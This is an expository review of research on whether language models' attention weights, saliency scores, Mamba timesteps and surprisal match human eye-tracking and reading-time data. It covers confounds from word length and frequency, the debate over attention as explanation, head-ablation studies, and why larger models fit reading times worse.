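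In *Human Attention during Goal-directed Reading Comprehension Relies on Task Optimization*, Zou, Zhang and colleagues (2021) gave people an exam question and then the passage that answered it. For each word, they took 144 attention weights, one per head, from BERT and similar models, and used linear regression to predict reading time from all the weights together. Predicted and actual times correlated at around .5.

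Attention weights in shallow layers followed properties such as word length and frequency. Those in deep layers followed how relevant a word was to the question, but only after fine-tuning. Similarly, word properties affected how long readers looked at a word on the first pass, while relevance mainly affected how often they returned to it. Native speakers' reading times depended only weakly on relevance. Zou and colleagues suggest that this is why last-layer attention matches human reading times so inconsistently. That may be right for fine-tuned models, but it can't explain the low figures for BERT without fine-tuning, which the mixing of words explains better.

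### How much of the match is word length?

None of these correlations satisfies premise 2 by itself, because the score could just reflect word length or frequency. In Hollenstein and Beinborn's data, word length correlated more strongly with how long people looked at each word than BERT's saliency did (.69 vs. .54 in GECO, .75 vs. .68 in ZuCo). Saliency also correlated with word length, at .65 in GECO and .72 in ZuCo.

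Their results allow a rough estimate of what saliency adds beyond word length. If saliency and reading time were related only through length, the correlation between them should be about the product of each one's correlation with length. For GECO, that product is .69 × .65 = .45, not far below the observed .54. For ZuCo, it is .75 × .72 = .54, and the observed correlation is .68.

A partial correlation turns the remaining gap into a correlation with length held constant. It subtracts the product from the observed correlation and divides by the variation that length leaves unexplained in both quantities:

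- GECO: (.54 − .69 × .65) / √((1 − .69²)(1 − .65²)) = .0915 / .550 ≈ .17
- ZuCo: (.68 − .75 × .72) / √((1 − .75²)(1 − .72²)) = .140 / .459 ≈ .31

The same formula works for frequency, which correlated negatively with both reading time (−.36 and −.52) and saliency (−.48 and −.65). It can also be reversed to calculate what length adds once saliency is held constant.

| Correlation with reading time | GECO | ZuCo |
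|---|---|---|
| Word length | .69 | .75 |
| BERT's saliency | .54 | .68 |
| BERT's saliency, holding length constant | .17 | .31 |
| BERT's saliency, holding frequency constant | .45 | .53 |
| Word length, holding BERT's saliency constant | .53 | .51 |

This arithmetic is only illustrative. The published coefficients are averages over sentences, and a partial correlation computed from averages is not the same as the average of the partial correlations. A proper analysis would use the scores of individual words and hold length and frequency constant together. Still, the difference in GECO is large. BERT's saliency adds little information about a word's reading time once its length is known (.17), while length adds a lot even when saliency is known (.53).

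The other studies also found that simple word properties can match human reading better than models do. In the German data of Morger and colleagues, word length alone correlated with reading time at .85, above the best model score. On the film reviews, Brandl and colleagues found that a list of word frequencies from the British National Corpus, a large collection of English text, matched readers better than the attention flow of any transformer they tested. BERT's attention flow beat the list on the Wikipedia sentences, so the result does not hold for every kind of reading.

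The problem also predates these models. *Modeling Human Reading with Neural Attention* (Hahn and Keller, 2016) describes a neural network that simulated which words readers would fixate. Across word classes, the network's fixation rates correlated with human rates about as strongly as word frequency did. But the network was numerically closer to the human rates, and its fixations depended on context in ways that frequency did not explain.

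Brandl and colleagues also compared words within the same class, and the agreement mostly disappeared. On film reviews, attention flow correlated with reading time at only .16 for nouns, .16 for verbs and .12 for proper nouns. Much of the overall match may therefore come from giving more weight to content words than to words like "the". Correlations often shrink when the items are more alike, but that is unlikely to fully explain the drop, because the E-Z Reader's correlations stayed steady across word classes. The transformers' correlations were also lowest for words that were hard to predict from the preceding ones, where the E-Z Reader's were still .3 to .4.

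Two analyses seem to show that models capture much more about reading times than word length and frequency do. Morger and colleagues used regression to predict each word's share of its sentence's reading time. In Dutch, length and frequency together explained 16% of the variation, while BERT's first-layer attention explained 53% alone and 64% with length and frequency added. But last-layer attention explained 51% alone, although it had matched readers poorly within sentences. The analysis pooled words from different sentences, which probably gave attention scores an advantage unrelated to reading, because they reflect sentence length, while a single word's length and frequency do not.

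Zou and colleagues' result is stronger. After they removed the effects of a word's position on the screen, length, frequency and surprisal, the attention weights still predicted the remaining variation in reading times at about .3, or about .2 when they also removed the effect of relevance to the question. Something in BERT's attention therefore corresponds to human reading beyond the obvious word properties. However, the regression used human reading times to decide how much each of the 144 weights should count, so the result shows that the information is present somewhere in the model's attention, not that its overall attention resembles a reader's.

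### Giving BERT the words that people look at

Brandl and colleagues also measured how much the words that people look at longest help BERT. In an input-reduction test, they fed a fine-tuned BERT the words of a sentence gradually, starting with those a given method ranked most important, and recorded how quickly the probability of the correct answer rose.

Two small networks trained only on the task gave the best rankings, although their scores matched human reading less well than attention flow did. Adding the most common words first did worse than adding words at random, as the researchers had expected. Rankings from human gaze did about as well as the E-Z Reader's on the film reviews. On the Wikipedia sentences, only the two small networks did better than human gaze, perhaps because the names that people looked at were also the words BERT needed.

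A score that matches readers better can therefore be a worse guide to the words the model needs. Morger and colleagues similarly say of their own results that a match with human reading does not show that a score reflects the model's inner workings. Whether attention explains a model's output at all is a separate question, which needs experiments that change the model.

### Larger and newer models

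Most of this evidence comes from BERT and related models, which are small and old by current standards. Computing attention or saliency requires access to a model's parameters, so outside researchers can run these tests only on open models.

Today's large language models mostly process text from left to right, which complicates the comparison. Hollenstein and Beinborn point out that each word in a sentence can influence only the predictions that come after it. Early words therefore get high scores because of their position. The layer that best matches gaze may also depend on the type of model. In *OASST-ETC Dataset*, Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025) recorded the gaze of 24 people reading chatbot answers. The first layer matched gaze best in models like BERT, but the middle and upper layers did in left-to-right models such as Llama 2.

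In *Do VLMs Align Better with Humans than LLMs Do during Natural Reading?*, Wu, Ma and colleagues (2026) tested open models with about 7 billion parameters against the eye movements of 52 people reading science articles. They used attention between pairs of words to predict regressions, the jumps back to earlier text. Regressions are a more natural comparison for attention than reading time is, because a regression and an attention weight both link one word to another. In two of three pairs of models, the model also trained on images predicted regressions slightly better than its text-only counterpart. The third pair showed no significant difference.

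Averaging over heads can hide differences within a model. Pinier and colleagues used sequences of symbols with an abstract pattern instead of ordinary text. In every model they tested, attention to novel items changed from pattern to pattern as human gaze did, while attention to repeated items changed in the opposite direction.

### Should frequency count as human-like?

Defenders of the comparison can object that controlling for word frequency removes too much. People take longer to recognise rare words, and they skip "the" partly because it carries so little information. If a model also gives more weight to rare words and content words, it may have a real similarity to human readers, and controlling for frequency and word class would remove part of that similarity.

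This objection is good for frequency and word class but poor for length. People take longer on long words partly because there are more letters to see, but BERT does not process individual letters. Its scores follow length indirectly, because long words tend to be rare and the software often splits them into several tokens. Both Morger and colleagues and Wu and colleagues add up the scores of a word's tokens, which tends to raise the totals of long words whatever the model has learned. That may be one reason why Wu and colleagues found a correlation of .24 with readers on film reviews even for an untrained BERT with random weights. In the calculation above, holding length constant also reduced the match far more than holding frequency constant.

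Comparing the same word in different sentences would help decide between the two views. A frequency list gives "worth" the same score in every sentence, so it cannot explain why people spend longer on it in one sentence than in another. If a model's score for "worth" rose and fell with reading times, the score would reflect something about context.

ZuCo allows a small test of this kind, because participants read 48 of its sentences both normally and while looking for a relation. Reading times under the two instructions correlated at .72. BERT's attention flow had an almost equally high correlation with normal reading, at .69, but only .62 with reading for the task. Even a BERT fine-tuned on that task matched normal reading better, at .67 against .61, so its attention flow did not follow the change in how people read.

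Brandl and Hollenstein found that, for English texts, multilingual BERT's first-layer attention correlated more strongly with the reading times of learners of English (.30 to .34) than with those of native speakers (.26). Among the learners, a larger English vocabulary went with a weaker match. If the match reflected skilled reading, models trained on huge amounts of text should resemble fluent readers most. Brandl and Hollenstein attribute the result to fluent readers skipping more words. Part of it may be statistical, since all skipped words tie at a reading time of zero, which makes their order harder to match.

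A fairer test for the defenders would compare readers with different knowledge. The German data that Morger and colleagues used come from experts and laypeople reading biology and physics textbooks. A technical term has the same length for everyone but is far more familiar to the experts. If extra training on physics texts improved a model's match with physicists on physics terms, but not with laypeople, its sensitivity to frequency would depend on experience, as a reader's does. If the match improved equally for both groups or not at all, there would be little reason to treat that sensitivity as more than a property of the words.

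## Do the parts of a model that resemble readers do the work?

The scores that best identified the words BERT needed were not the ones that best matched human reading. This is a problem for premise 1, that the quantity a researcher compares with reading times reflects how the model reaches its output. Researchers can test this premise directly by changing the part of the model that resembles readers and checking whether the output changes.

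### Plausible and faithful explanations

Researchers often present a map of attention weights or saliency scores as an explanation of what a model did. In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) distinguish plausible explanations, which convince people, from faithful ones, which accurately reflect the model's reasoning. An explanation can have either quality without the other.

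Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. People would make better decisions with this system because sensible-looking highlights would accompany correct answers, but the highlights would be unrelated to the model's reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg conclude that people cannot judge an explanation's faithfulness by inspecting it, since anyone who already understood the model would not need the explanation. They also advise against scoring explanations against human answers, which reflect what people think the model should do.

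Eye-tracking data provide a human standard for a model's importance scores. Matching human gaze makes the scores plausible, but doesn't test whether they are faithful. To test that, researchers have to change something and see how the output changes. For example, if an explanation ranks "soundtrack" as the most important word, deleting "soundtrack" should affect the output more than deleting "price".

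Another test is to randomise the model's parameters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026), a study of a newer tool that describes a model's internal activity in words, repeats an older argument that a method explains nothing about a model if the method's output stays the same after this change. Saliency only partly passes, because its match with readers was weaker in an untrained BERT but did not disappear.

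The choice of saliency method matters too. Ding and Koehn (2021), in *Evaluating Saliency Methods for Neural Language Models*, checked whether three gradient-based methods gave the most weight to nouns that agreed in number with the verb the model predicted. For example, after "U.S. companies wanting to expand in Europe", "companies" should matter most for predicting "are". For a transformer on sentences from an annotated news corpus, the basic gradient method passed 55% of the time, while a method that averages over noisy copies of the input passed 84%. This tests plausibility, but it shows how much results for the same model can vary with the method. Ding and Koehn also tried using the length of the gradient vector, as Hollenstein and Beinborn did in their comparison with readers, but dropped it because it did much worse in early tests.

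Jacovi and Goldberg think a strictly faithful explanation will probably never exist, because every explanation simplifies. They recommend asking how faithful a method is for a particular model and task. Premise 1 can also be true to a degree.

### The dispute over attention

In 2019, researchers began to argue about whether attention weights explain a model's output. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) tested recurrent networks, an older design that processes text word by word, with one layer of attention on top. In text classification, the average rank correlation between attention and gradient-based importance ranged from .08 to .47, depending on the dataset and class. They also looked for different attention weights that would leave the prediction unchanged. For one negative film review, the network had put a lot of attention on "waste". When they moved that attention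 to "was", the predicted probability that the review was negative stayed the same.

Different attention weights can produce the same output because attention takes a weighted average. If two positions both contribute the value 2, the average is 2 whether the weights are .9 and .1 or .1 and .9. In a recurrent network, each position already contains information from the words around it, so several positions may contribute similar values. Attention correlated better with importance, at .65 to .81, in simpler networks that processed each word separately.

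Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, deleted the item with the most attention and rescaled the remaining weights. In 84 to 90% of texts, neither this deletion nor deleting a random item instead changed the network's decision. This may be partly because texts often repeat the same evidence. When only one of the two deletions changed the decision, it was usually the deletion of the most-attended item. Serrano and Smith therefore described attention as a noisy predictor of importance.

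Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019) replied in *Attention is not not Explanation* that a network learns its attention weights together with its other parameters, so replacing the attention weights with arbitrary ones is weak evidence about the original network. They also argued that attention may provide one explanation even if others exist. On some of the datasets, networks that gave every word equal attention did almost as well as normal ones, so those datasets cannot settle whether attention explains a network's predictions.

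Wiegreffe and Pinter then trained whole networks to imitate the original predictions while using different attention. This worked, but the new attention weights were usually less informative. On film reviews, a simple classifier that saw each word in isolation scored .905 out of 1 when given the original weights and .700 when given the alternative ones. The original attention had therefore captured something about which words mattered. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that whether attention is an explanation depends on whether one wants a plausible or a faithful one.

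Five years later, *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) still found no definitive theoretical support for either side. In practice, the two sides' results are compatible. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (Kadem and Zheng, 2026) describes the resulting position: attention patterns can suggest hypotheses about a model, but only interventions can test them.

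Recent work on generative models supports this. An attention weight shows where information can come from, but not what the model does with it. Dangal and Shakya (2026), in *Attention Degradation, Function Token Anchoring, and the Limits of Attention-Based Intervention*, increased small models' attention to articles, prepositions and punctuation by 16 to 24%. This had no effect on two models, possibly harmed a third, and had mixed effects on a fourth that roughly cancelled out. *Semantic Gravity Wells* (2026) found that models instructed not to use a certain word gave almost the same attention to that word in the instruction when they used it anyway (.011) as when they avoided it (.012).

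### How to test a part of a model

The simplest intervention is ablation, which means switching off part of a model and measuring how much worse it performs. Researchers can set an attention head's output to zero, or replace it with the head's average output, which is less likely to put the model in a state it wouldn't normally enter. In activation patching, researchers change the input so that the model fails, then insert one head's output from a run on the original input. If the correct answer becomes more likely, the head carries information that helps produce it.

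Ablation studies soon showed that an attention head can assign high weights without being important to the model's performance. In work that Kadem and Zheng review, heads that put high weights on neighbouring words were among the least important, while heads that focused on rare words were essential despite lower average weights. Most heads could be removed without a serious loss of performance.

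But a small effect doesn't prove that a head does nothing. If two heads do the same job, removing either one changes little, but removing both may make performance much worse. *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* (2026) lists other requirements. Researchers must remove a head's output before the model mixes it with other heads' outputs, use a performance measure that still has room to change, and compare the result with matched controls on data not used to choose the heads.

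### Removing the heads that resemble people

In September 2026, Pinier and colleagues applied these methods to attention heads that resemble people. The task was to complete abstract patterns, of which there were eight. People saw seven icons in a pattern such as AAABAAA and chose the eighth, here B. The models were given three solved examples and then the same kind of puzzle in words, such as "hat hat hat risk hat hat hat".

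The human data came from an earlier experiment that recruited 25 adults and recorded their eye movements and the electrical activity of their brains over as many as 400 puzzles each. Pinier and colleagues used the signal from the front of the head during the 600 milliseconds after the start of each fixation. They tested 17 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters, mostly from the Llama and Qwen families, and gave every attention head three scores:

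- The brain score measures whether the patterns that produced similar brain responses also produced similar outputs from the head. It is a rank correlation over the 28 possible pairs of patterns.
- The patching score estimates how much the head's normal output raises the probability of the correct answer when the researchers have scrambled the patterns in the prompt.
- The concept score measures whether the head responds to the abstract pattern itself, regardless of whether the puzzle uses English words, German words or symbols.

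If the brain-like heads contributed most to the model's output, heads with high brain scores should also have high patching scores. The correlation between the two averaged only .017 across the models and never exceeded .077. Brain scores correlated slightly more strongly with concept scores, averaging .10, though the correlation was negative in some models.

The researchers then removed more and more heads, starting with those that scored highest on a given measure, and compared the drop in accuracy with the drop from removing the same number of random heads. They also ranked heads by two attention profiles found among the most brain-like heads of one Llama model. Some of those heads attended mainly to the odd symbol out, such as the B in AAABAAA, and others to the repeated symbols.

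| Heads removed first | Largest extra loss of accuracy, compared with random heads | Share of heads removed at that point |
|---|---|---|
| Highest patching score | 42.6 points | 12.5% |
| Highest concept score | 20.7 points | 19.5% |
| Highest brain score | 12.8 points | 24.5% |
| Most attention to repeated symbols | 11.2 points | 15.5% |
| Most attention to the odd symbol | 0.3 points at most | Any share tested |

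The brain-like heads contributed somewhat to the models' performance. Removing them did more harm than removing random heads in 15 of the 17 models, but much less harm than removing the heads with the highest patching scores.

The comparison with gaze is closer to the reading studies. For each pattern, Pinier and colleagues calculated how people divided their looking time among the seven icons and compared this with where the heads attended. In every model, attention correlated positively with human gaze for heads that focused on the odd symbol (mean .373) and negatively for heads that focused on repeated symbols (mean −.285). Yet removing the positively correlated heads generally reduced accuracy less than removing random heads did, with a difference of 14 points once 30% of heads were gone. Removing the negatively correlated heads reduced accuracy more than removing random ones.

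Removing these heads does less damage than removing heads at random, but this doesn't mean the model is better off without them. A random selection will include some of the few heads the model depends on most, so a selection with fewer of those will do less damage even if none of its heads are harmful.

These results have important limits:

- The match with gaze appeared only after the researchers subtracted the average for each position in the sequence, leaving the changes from pattern to pattern. Without this step, both correlations were slightly negative.
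- In five of the eight patterns, the odd symbol was also the correct answer. The match averaged .47 on those five and .12 on the other three, so people and heads may both have been attending to the answer, not to the odd one out.
- The random heads did not come from the same layers as the heads they stood in for. In the main Llama model, removing 130 odd-symbol heads from roughly the same layers as the 130 strongest repeated-symbol heads cost 15 points of accuracy, compared with 5.5 for the repeated-symbol heads themselves. This reverses the order in the table, so a head's position in the model may matter as much as its resemblance to people.
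- Completing patterns is not reading. The researchers did test the main Llama model on ordinary prose, where removing odd-symbol heads did about as much damage as removing random ones, but they had no gaze data for that text.

The study is good evidence that resemblance to people doesn't reliably identify the heads a model needs most. It is weaker evidence that gaze-like heads are unimportant, because of the 15-point loss and because other heads may be able to take over their function.

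### Brain-like units that do matter

Pinier and colleagues cite two studies that seem to suggest the opposite. In *The LLM Language Network*, AlKhamissi and colleagues (2025) used a method from neuroscience to find the units in a model that respond to language, which were causally important and more brain-like than random units. In *When Language Models Lose Their Mind*, Merlin and Toneva (2026) trained models to predict brain activity poorly, and the models then did worse on other tasks.

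Pinier and colleagues argue that these results need not conflict with theirs, since the studies chose and changed the models' parts in different ways. That seems right, because AlKhamissi and colleagues started with units that respond to language and found that they were brain-like, but the most brain-like units need not be the important ones. Merlin and Toneva's result is harder to set aside, because they directly changed how closely the model resembled the brain. However, training changes a whole model at once, so it may have damaged something that both brain prediction and the other tasks depend on.

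### Specialized heads and reading-time fit

Attention heads also affect surprisal, since they help produce the model's word probabilities. During training, a transformer's surprisal fits human reading times better at first, but the fit then levels off or declines even as the model gets better at predicting text. In *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition*, Aoyama and Wilcox (2025) suspected that the rapid emergence of specialized attention heads early in training caused this pattern. Some of these heads link grammatically related words. Others, called induction heads, help the model copy earlier text. If "A B" occurred earlier and "A" appears again, they make "B" more likely as the next word.

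The first experiment compared when a model's fit to human reading peaked with when its specialized heads emerged. It used Pythia models, whose developers published versions saved throughout training, and small GPT-2 models trained for the study. The amount of text a model had seen when its fit peaked varied by three orders of magnitude, but the peak came at about the time the heads emerged. This held for the Dundee, Provo and Natural Stories datasets, but not for MECO.

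In the second experiment, they switched off one head at a time. If the specialized heads' attention patterns were lowering the fit, removing those heads should have improved it. This seemed to happen in one small Pythia model on the Dundee data, where the correlation between how strongly a head copied and how much its removal helped was .7. But the 200 correlations they calculated across models, training stages, datasets and head types were inconsistent. Removing copying heads tended to help in Pythia and hurt in GPT-2, and removing grammatical heads tended to do the opposite.

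Aoyama and Wilcox report that no correlation stayed significant after they corrected for the number of tests. That is puzzling, because a correlation of .7 across that model's 48 heads should easily remain significant. The reversal between model families is a better reason to doubt that the heads' attention patterns themselves lower the fit.

The third experiment penalised the attention patterns of specialized heads during training, to discourage those heads from forming. Two-layer models with a penalty on grammatical attention generally had a better final fit than normal models. A penalty on copying had mixed results, and made the fit worse on MECO. The decline in fit often became smaller but didn't disappear. Aoyama and Wilcox infer that when specialized heads emerge, they change what a model learns afterwards, and that this later learning lowers the fit. They call their results "somewhat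 inconclusive", and the penalties may also have affected the fit in some other way.

The penalty on grammatical attention made the models better at predicting reading times but worse at a test of grammar. People also rely on grammar when they read, so a model's fit to reading times can improve when an ability that both people and models need is weakened.

### A match without attention

Some language models, such as Mamba, have no attention. Mamba keeps a running memory and updates it with each token. A quantity called the timestep controls how much of the old memory it keeps. If part of the memory keeps half its content when the timestep is 1, it keeps 0.5^0.1 ≈ 93% when the timestep is 0.1 and 0.5² = 25% when it is 2. A larger timestep also gives the new token more influence.

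Yamamoto, Isono and colleagues (2026), in *Timesteps of Mamba Align with Human Reading Times*, found that people tend to take longer to read words with larger timesteps. In the best layer of a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters, the timestep explained 22% of the variation in self-paced reading times in Natural Stories, compared with 21% for GPT-2's surprisal. Timesteps in many layers still improved predictions slightly after the researchers accounted for word length, frequency and surprisal. In a smaller Mamba model, adding the best layer's timestep raised the explained variation from about 53% to 54%. The match was much weaker for eye-tracking data. On OneStop, the timestep alone explained at most 4% of the variation in gaze duration and 1% in go-past time.

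Mamba's timestep directly controls what the model forgets, so a match with it is a better candidate for premise 1 than a match with an attention map alone. Despite its name, the timestep does not measure how long Mamba spends on a word, because Mamba, like a transformer, does about the same amount of computation for every token.

Yamamoto and colleagues also tested whether the layers that matched readers did important work. They asked the smaller model to repeat a six-digit number after hundreds of tokens of filler. Layers 16 and 17, which best predicted reading times in Natural Stories, were important. With layer 17's memory switched off, the model never got the number right. But switching off layers 7 and 13 also caused a notable drop in accuracy, although their timesteps did not reliably improve the prediction of reading times beyond word length, frequency and position. Nor were layers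 16 and 17 especially good at predicting reading times in OneStop. In this model, some reader-like layers matter, but matching readers is a poor guide to which layers matter.

The result also weakens the claim that attention is the mechanism that models and readers share, because Mamba matches reading times without it. Premise 4 was meant to rule out this problem, where two quite different procedures both match reading times. Attention and Mamba's memory probably both select which parts of the earlier text to use, as readers do. But almost any system that understands a long text must select from it somehow, so this similarity is weak evidence about how people do it.

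## Do a model's word predictions match human reading times?

Surprisal can be calculated for any system that gives words a probability, from a modern transformer to a simple table of word counts, so it allows a much wider comparison than attention weights or Mamba's timesteps. This makes it a good way to test premise 4, that a system that worked differently from people would be unlikely to agree with them as closely.

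### Why an unexpected word should take longer

Surprisal theory originally included a claim about process. According to Buxó-Lugo and colleagues, Hale took his probabilities from a parser, a program that works out a sentence's grammatical structure as the words arrive. He predicted only that reading times would rise as the parser's probabilities fell.

Levy's version explains why the cost should be proportional to surprisal. On this view, a reader has several interpretations of a sentence in mind, each with a probability, and a new word forces the reader to revise those probabilities. Suppose there are four equally likely interpretations, each of which fixes the next word, and the next word rules out three of them. The word had a probability of 1/4, so its surprisal is 2 bits. The surviving interpretation has gone from a probability of 1/4 to 1. The size of this revision, measured by the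 Kullback–Leibler divergence, is

1 × log₂(1 / ¼) = 2 bits

The two numbers are equal for any set of interpretations, as long as each interpretation determines the next word. This is why supporters say the theory doesn't depend on how the reader represents a sentence.

The logarithm also follows from the idea that people process a word bit by bit. If a word's processing time is the sum of the times for its parts, and each time depends only on probability, then the function f that relates probability to time must satisfy f(p × q) = f(p) + f(q). Logarithms are the only continuous functions that do. A fall in probability from 1/1,000 to 1/2,000 should therefore slow a reader down as much as a fall from 1/2 to 1/4.

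### How researchers measure the fit

To measure reading-time fit, researchers compare two regressions:

1. They divide the reading data into a part for fitting the regressions and a held-out part for testing them.
2. They fit a baseline regression that predicts reading times from word length, frequency and similar properties.
3. They fit a second regression that also uses the model's surprisal.
4. For each held-out word, they calculate how probable each regression made the observed reading time. The fit is the sum or average of the differences in log-likelihood:

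fit = Σ [log p(time | baseline and surprisal) − log p(time | baseline)]

Testing on held-out words matters because adding a predictor to a regression, even random noise, almost always improves the fit to its training data.

A difficult word also slows reading of the next word, so both regressions need information about the previous word. In *Beyond Static and Linear*, Bu, Yang and colleagues (2026) include the previous word's length, frequency and reading time in the baseline, and add its surprisal in the second regression.

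In an invented example using the soundtrack sentence, the second regression adds 4 milliseconds for each bit of a word's own surprisal and 2 milliseconds for each bit of the previous word's. If "worth" has a surprisal of 9 bits, the previous word, "is", has 2 bits, and the other properties account for 265 milliseconds, the predicted time for "worth" is 265 + 4 × 9 + 2 × 2 = 305 milliseconds. If both regressions assume normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 50 milliseconds, the gain for a word is the baseline's squared error minus the second regression's squared error, divided by 2 × 50².

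| Word | Observed time (ms) | Baseline prediction | Prediction with surprisal | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| worth | 315 | 290 | 265 + 36 + 4 = 305 | .105 |
| price | 280 | 292 | 270 + 4 + 2 = 276 | .026 |
| admission | 330 | 325 | 300 + 12 + 1 = 313 | −.053 |

Surprisal makes the prediction for "admission" worse, but the average gain is still positive, at .026 nats (the unit used with natural logarithms). Gains in real data are smaller, so some researchers report them in millinats, or thousandths of a nat.

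### Surprisal does predict reading times

The basic effect is well established. *The Depth of a Prediction* (Riccio and Maturo, 2026) cites two large studies. Wilcox, Pimentel and colleagues (2023) found that surprisal improved the prediction of held-out reading times in eleven languages. Shain and colleagues (2024) analysed over 2.2 million data points from six English datasets and found that readers slowed down in proportion to surprisal, as the theory predicts.

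Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Analysis of the Predictive Power of LM Surprisal*, trained their own Chinese models and found that surprisal improved the fit to reading times in all three datasets, for every model size and at every stage of training they checked. Chinese had looked like an exception because two earlier studies found no reliable effect. Zhu, Xu and colleagues point out that one of those studies used small datasets and models not trained mainly on Chinese.

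The effect is also small after accounting for other word properties. Riccio and Maturo tested ten models on eight English datasets, using a baseline that already included each word's length, frequency and predictability from the previous word. Adding the model's surprisal for the current word improved the fit in 79 of 80 combinations of model and dataset, by an average of 5.94 millinats per word. That corresponds to roughly 1% of the variation in reading times that the baseline left unexplained.

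Surprisal matches human reading times beyond the effects of word length and frequency, which satisfies premise 2, at least for this measure. Premise 4 depends mainly on which systems produce this match.

### Larger models fit worse

Until about 2022, studies consistently found that models that predicted text better also fitted reading times better, but the trend then reversed. The earlier findings had suggested that as language models improved, they also became better models of human readers.

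Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, compared 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used self-paced reading times from Natural Stories and go-past times from Dundee. In each family, the models' word predictions fitted the reading times less well with each increase in model size.

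Larger models predicted names, other nouns and adjectives too well to match human reading times. For instance, a large model gives "Presley" a probability close to 1 after "Elvis", but readers still spend time on the name. For the groups of nouns and adjectives that drove the trend, the largest models' average surprisal was typically more than 2 bits below the smallest models'.

Larger models have lower surprisal overall, so the regression assigns more milliseconds to each bit. This makes the predicted reading times too long for words like "could" and "might", which have about the same surprisal in small and large models.

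The baseline in this study was weaker than it should be because it left out word frequency. But earlier work on GPT-2 found the same trend with frequency included, and Riccio and Maturo found it with a stricter baseline and held-out words. In their data, larger models fit worse in 18 of 24 comparisons within a model family. The reversal is therefore common in English, though not universal.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best*, reconciled the older and newer results. They tracked eight Pythia models, with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, as they trained on the same text in the same order. Most of the models fitted reading times best after about two billion tokens, less than 1% of their training, and at that point size made no systematic difference. By the end of training, after about 300 billion tokens, each larger model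 fitted worse than the next smaller one.

They also trained eight smaller models. Among these, fit improved with size up to a model with only two layers, then declined. So the earlier studies were probably testing models smaller than this, and the later ones larger models. The peak's exact position is less certain, because the baseline again left out frequency, and also spillover.

### Do large models know too much?

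Oh and Linzen argue that large models fit badly because their memory is superhuman in two ways.

One difference is that large models have a better long-term memory for facts and phrases than human readers. A reader who sees "Elvis Presley was born in the city of" may well not know that the next word is "Tupelo". A large model probably does, because it has read far more and forgets much less. By the age of 12, an English-speaking child has typically experienced at most 100 million words, while Llama 3 was trained on as many as 15 trillion. Pythia fits human reading times best after training on two billion tokens, which is still more than ten times the child's total.

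Some of the best evidence for this explanation comes from readers with specialist knowledge. Oh and Linzen cite a study in which extra training on biology and physics textbooks made models better at predicting how experts in those subjects read. Too much of this training made the fit worse again. This suggests that the fit depends on how closely the model's knowledge matches the reader's.

Models also differ from human readers in their short-term memory for the text. A transformer can look back at any earlier word within its context window, and its representation of that word does not fade. If a story mentions onions and brings them up again thousands of words later, the model can use the first mention to predict the second. Human readers also get confused by sentences like "The rat the cat the dog chased loved ate the malt", where several nouns could be mistaken for the subject of "ate",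 and models underestimate how much readers slow down at such verbs. Repeated passages and misleading sentences cause similar mismatches.

Zhu and colleagues cite a study in which the reversal persisted in models trained on text filtered to exclude overlap with the test passages. This is evidence against the simpler explanation that large models had already seen those passages during training.

Oh and Linzen call the evidence for their account observational and preliminary. Most of it comes from ordinary prose, where nobody controlled what the readers knew or had to remember. They propose asking readers whether they know certain facts, then timing them as they read sentences about those facts. If memory is the problem, a large model should predict reading times well when the reader knows the fact and badly when the reader does not.

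### Giving models a worse memory

If short-term memory is part of the problem, limiting a model's memory should improve its fit to human reading times. Several studies found that it does, some by making attention favour recent words and another by giving the model only a few words of context.

Bu and colleagues tested the idea more widely. They trained small transformers with two or four layers on three collections of text, with 10 million, 100 million and 2 billion tokens, and tested them on six English datasets. They compared ordinary attention with four kinds of constraint:

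- a penalty that grows with the distance between two words
- a window that lets each layer see only the last two, three or five tokens, including the current one
- a learned gate, which makes the model forget more after some words than after others
- a rule that reduces attention to a word when the words after it have already received a lot

None of these significantly improved the fit in any setting, and the short windows made it significantly worse in all of them. The two constraints that depend on which words come in between did better than the others, and one of them ranked first in five of the six settings, but the differences were too small to be reliable.

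This result casts doubt on the earlier improvements, but it is a weak test of Oh and Linzen's explanation. Among Bu and colleagues' models, those that predicted text better also fitted reading times better (perplexity and fit correlated at −.92). These models had not reached the point where better prediction worsens the fit, so they probably had little superhuman memory to remove. A fairer test would apply the same constraints to models large enough and trained for long enough to have passed that point.

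### Are reading times just word statistics?

Michaelov and Levy (2026), in *N-gram-like Language Models Predict Naturalistic Reading Time Best*, propose instead that ordinary reading times mostly reflect n-gram statistics, or counts of short word sequences. A unigram count is how often a word occurs, a bigram count is how often it follows the word before it, and a trigram count is how often it follows the two words before it.

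The first experiment compared eye-tracking data from the Provo corpus with surprisal calculated from counts in six huge collections of text. Surprisal based on single words (unigrams) and word pairs (bigrams) generally correlated best with reading times. The correlation grew progressively weaker for longer sequences, although they contain more information about the next word.

They then followed Pythia models through training. Models tend to learn word frequencies first, then word pairs, then longer patterns. A model's surprisal correlated most strongly with reading times at almost the same point in training as it did with n-gram surprisal. For first-pass reading times in Provo, the correlations with reading times and with bigram surprisal rose and fell together almost perfectly (r = .993). The pattern also held in two other model families and in GECO.

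Michaelov and Levy attribute this to the speed of reading. People typically spend less than 250 milliseconds on a word, and the eye needs at least 110 milliseconds to prepare a jump. By their calculation, a reader has to start preparing to leave a word no more than 450 milliseconds after first looking at the previous word. Brain recordings suggest that people are still retrieving the previous word's meaning at that point and have not yet fitted it into the sentence. Any prediction that affects when the eye jumps must therefore often rely on an incomplete understanding of the context.

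Michaelov and Levy's account is compatible with Oh and Linzen's. A model that knows Elvis's birthplace may fit reading times worse both because it has that knowledge and because its predictions have moved away from n-gram statistics. But Oh and Linzen think that a model with human knowledge and human memory would fit well, while Michaelov and Levy's account suggests that even such a model might fit badly if it used the whole context to make predictions that readers form too late to guide their eye movements.

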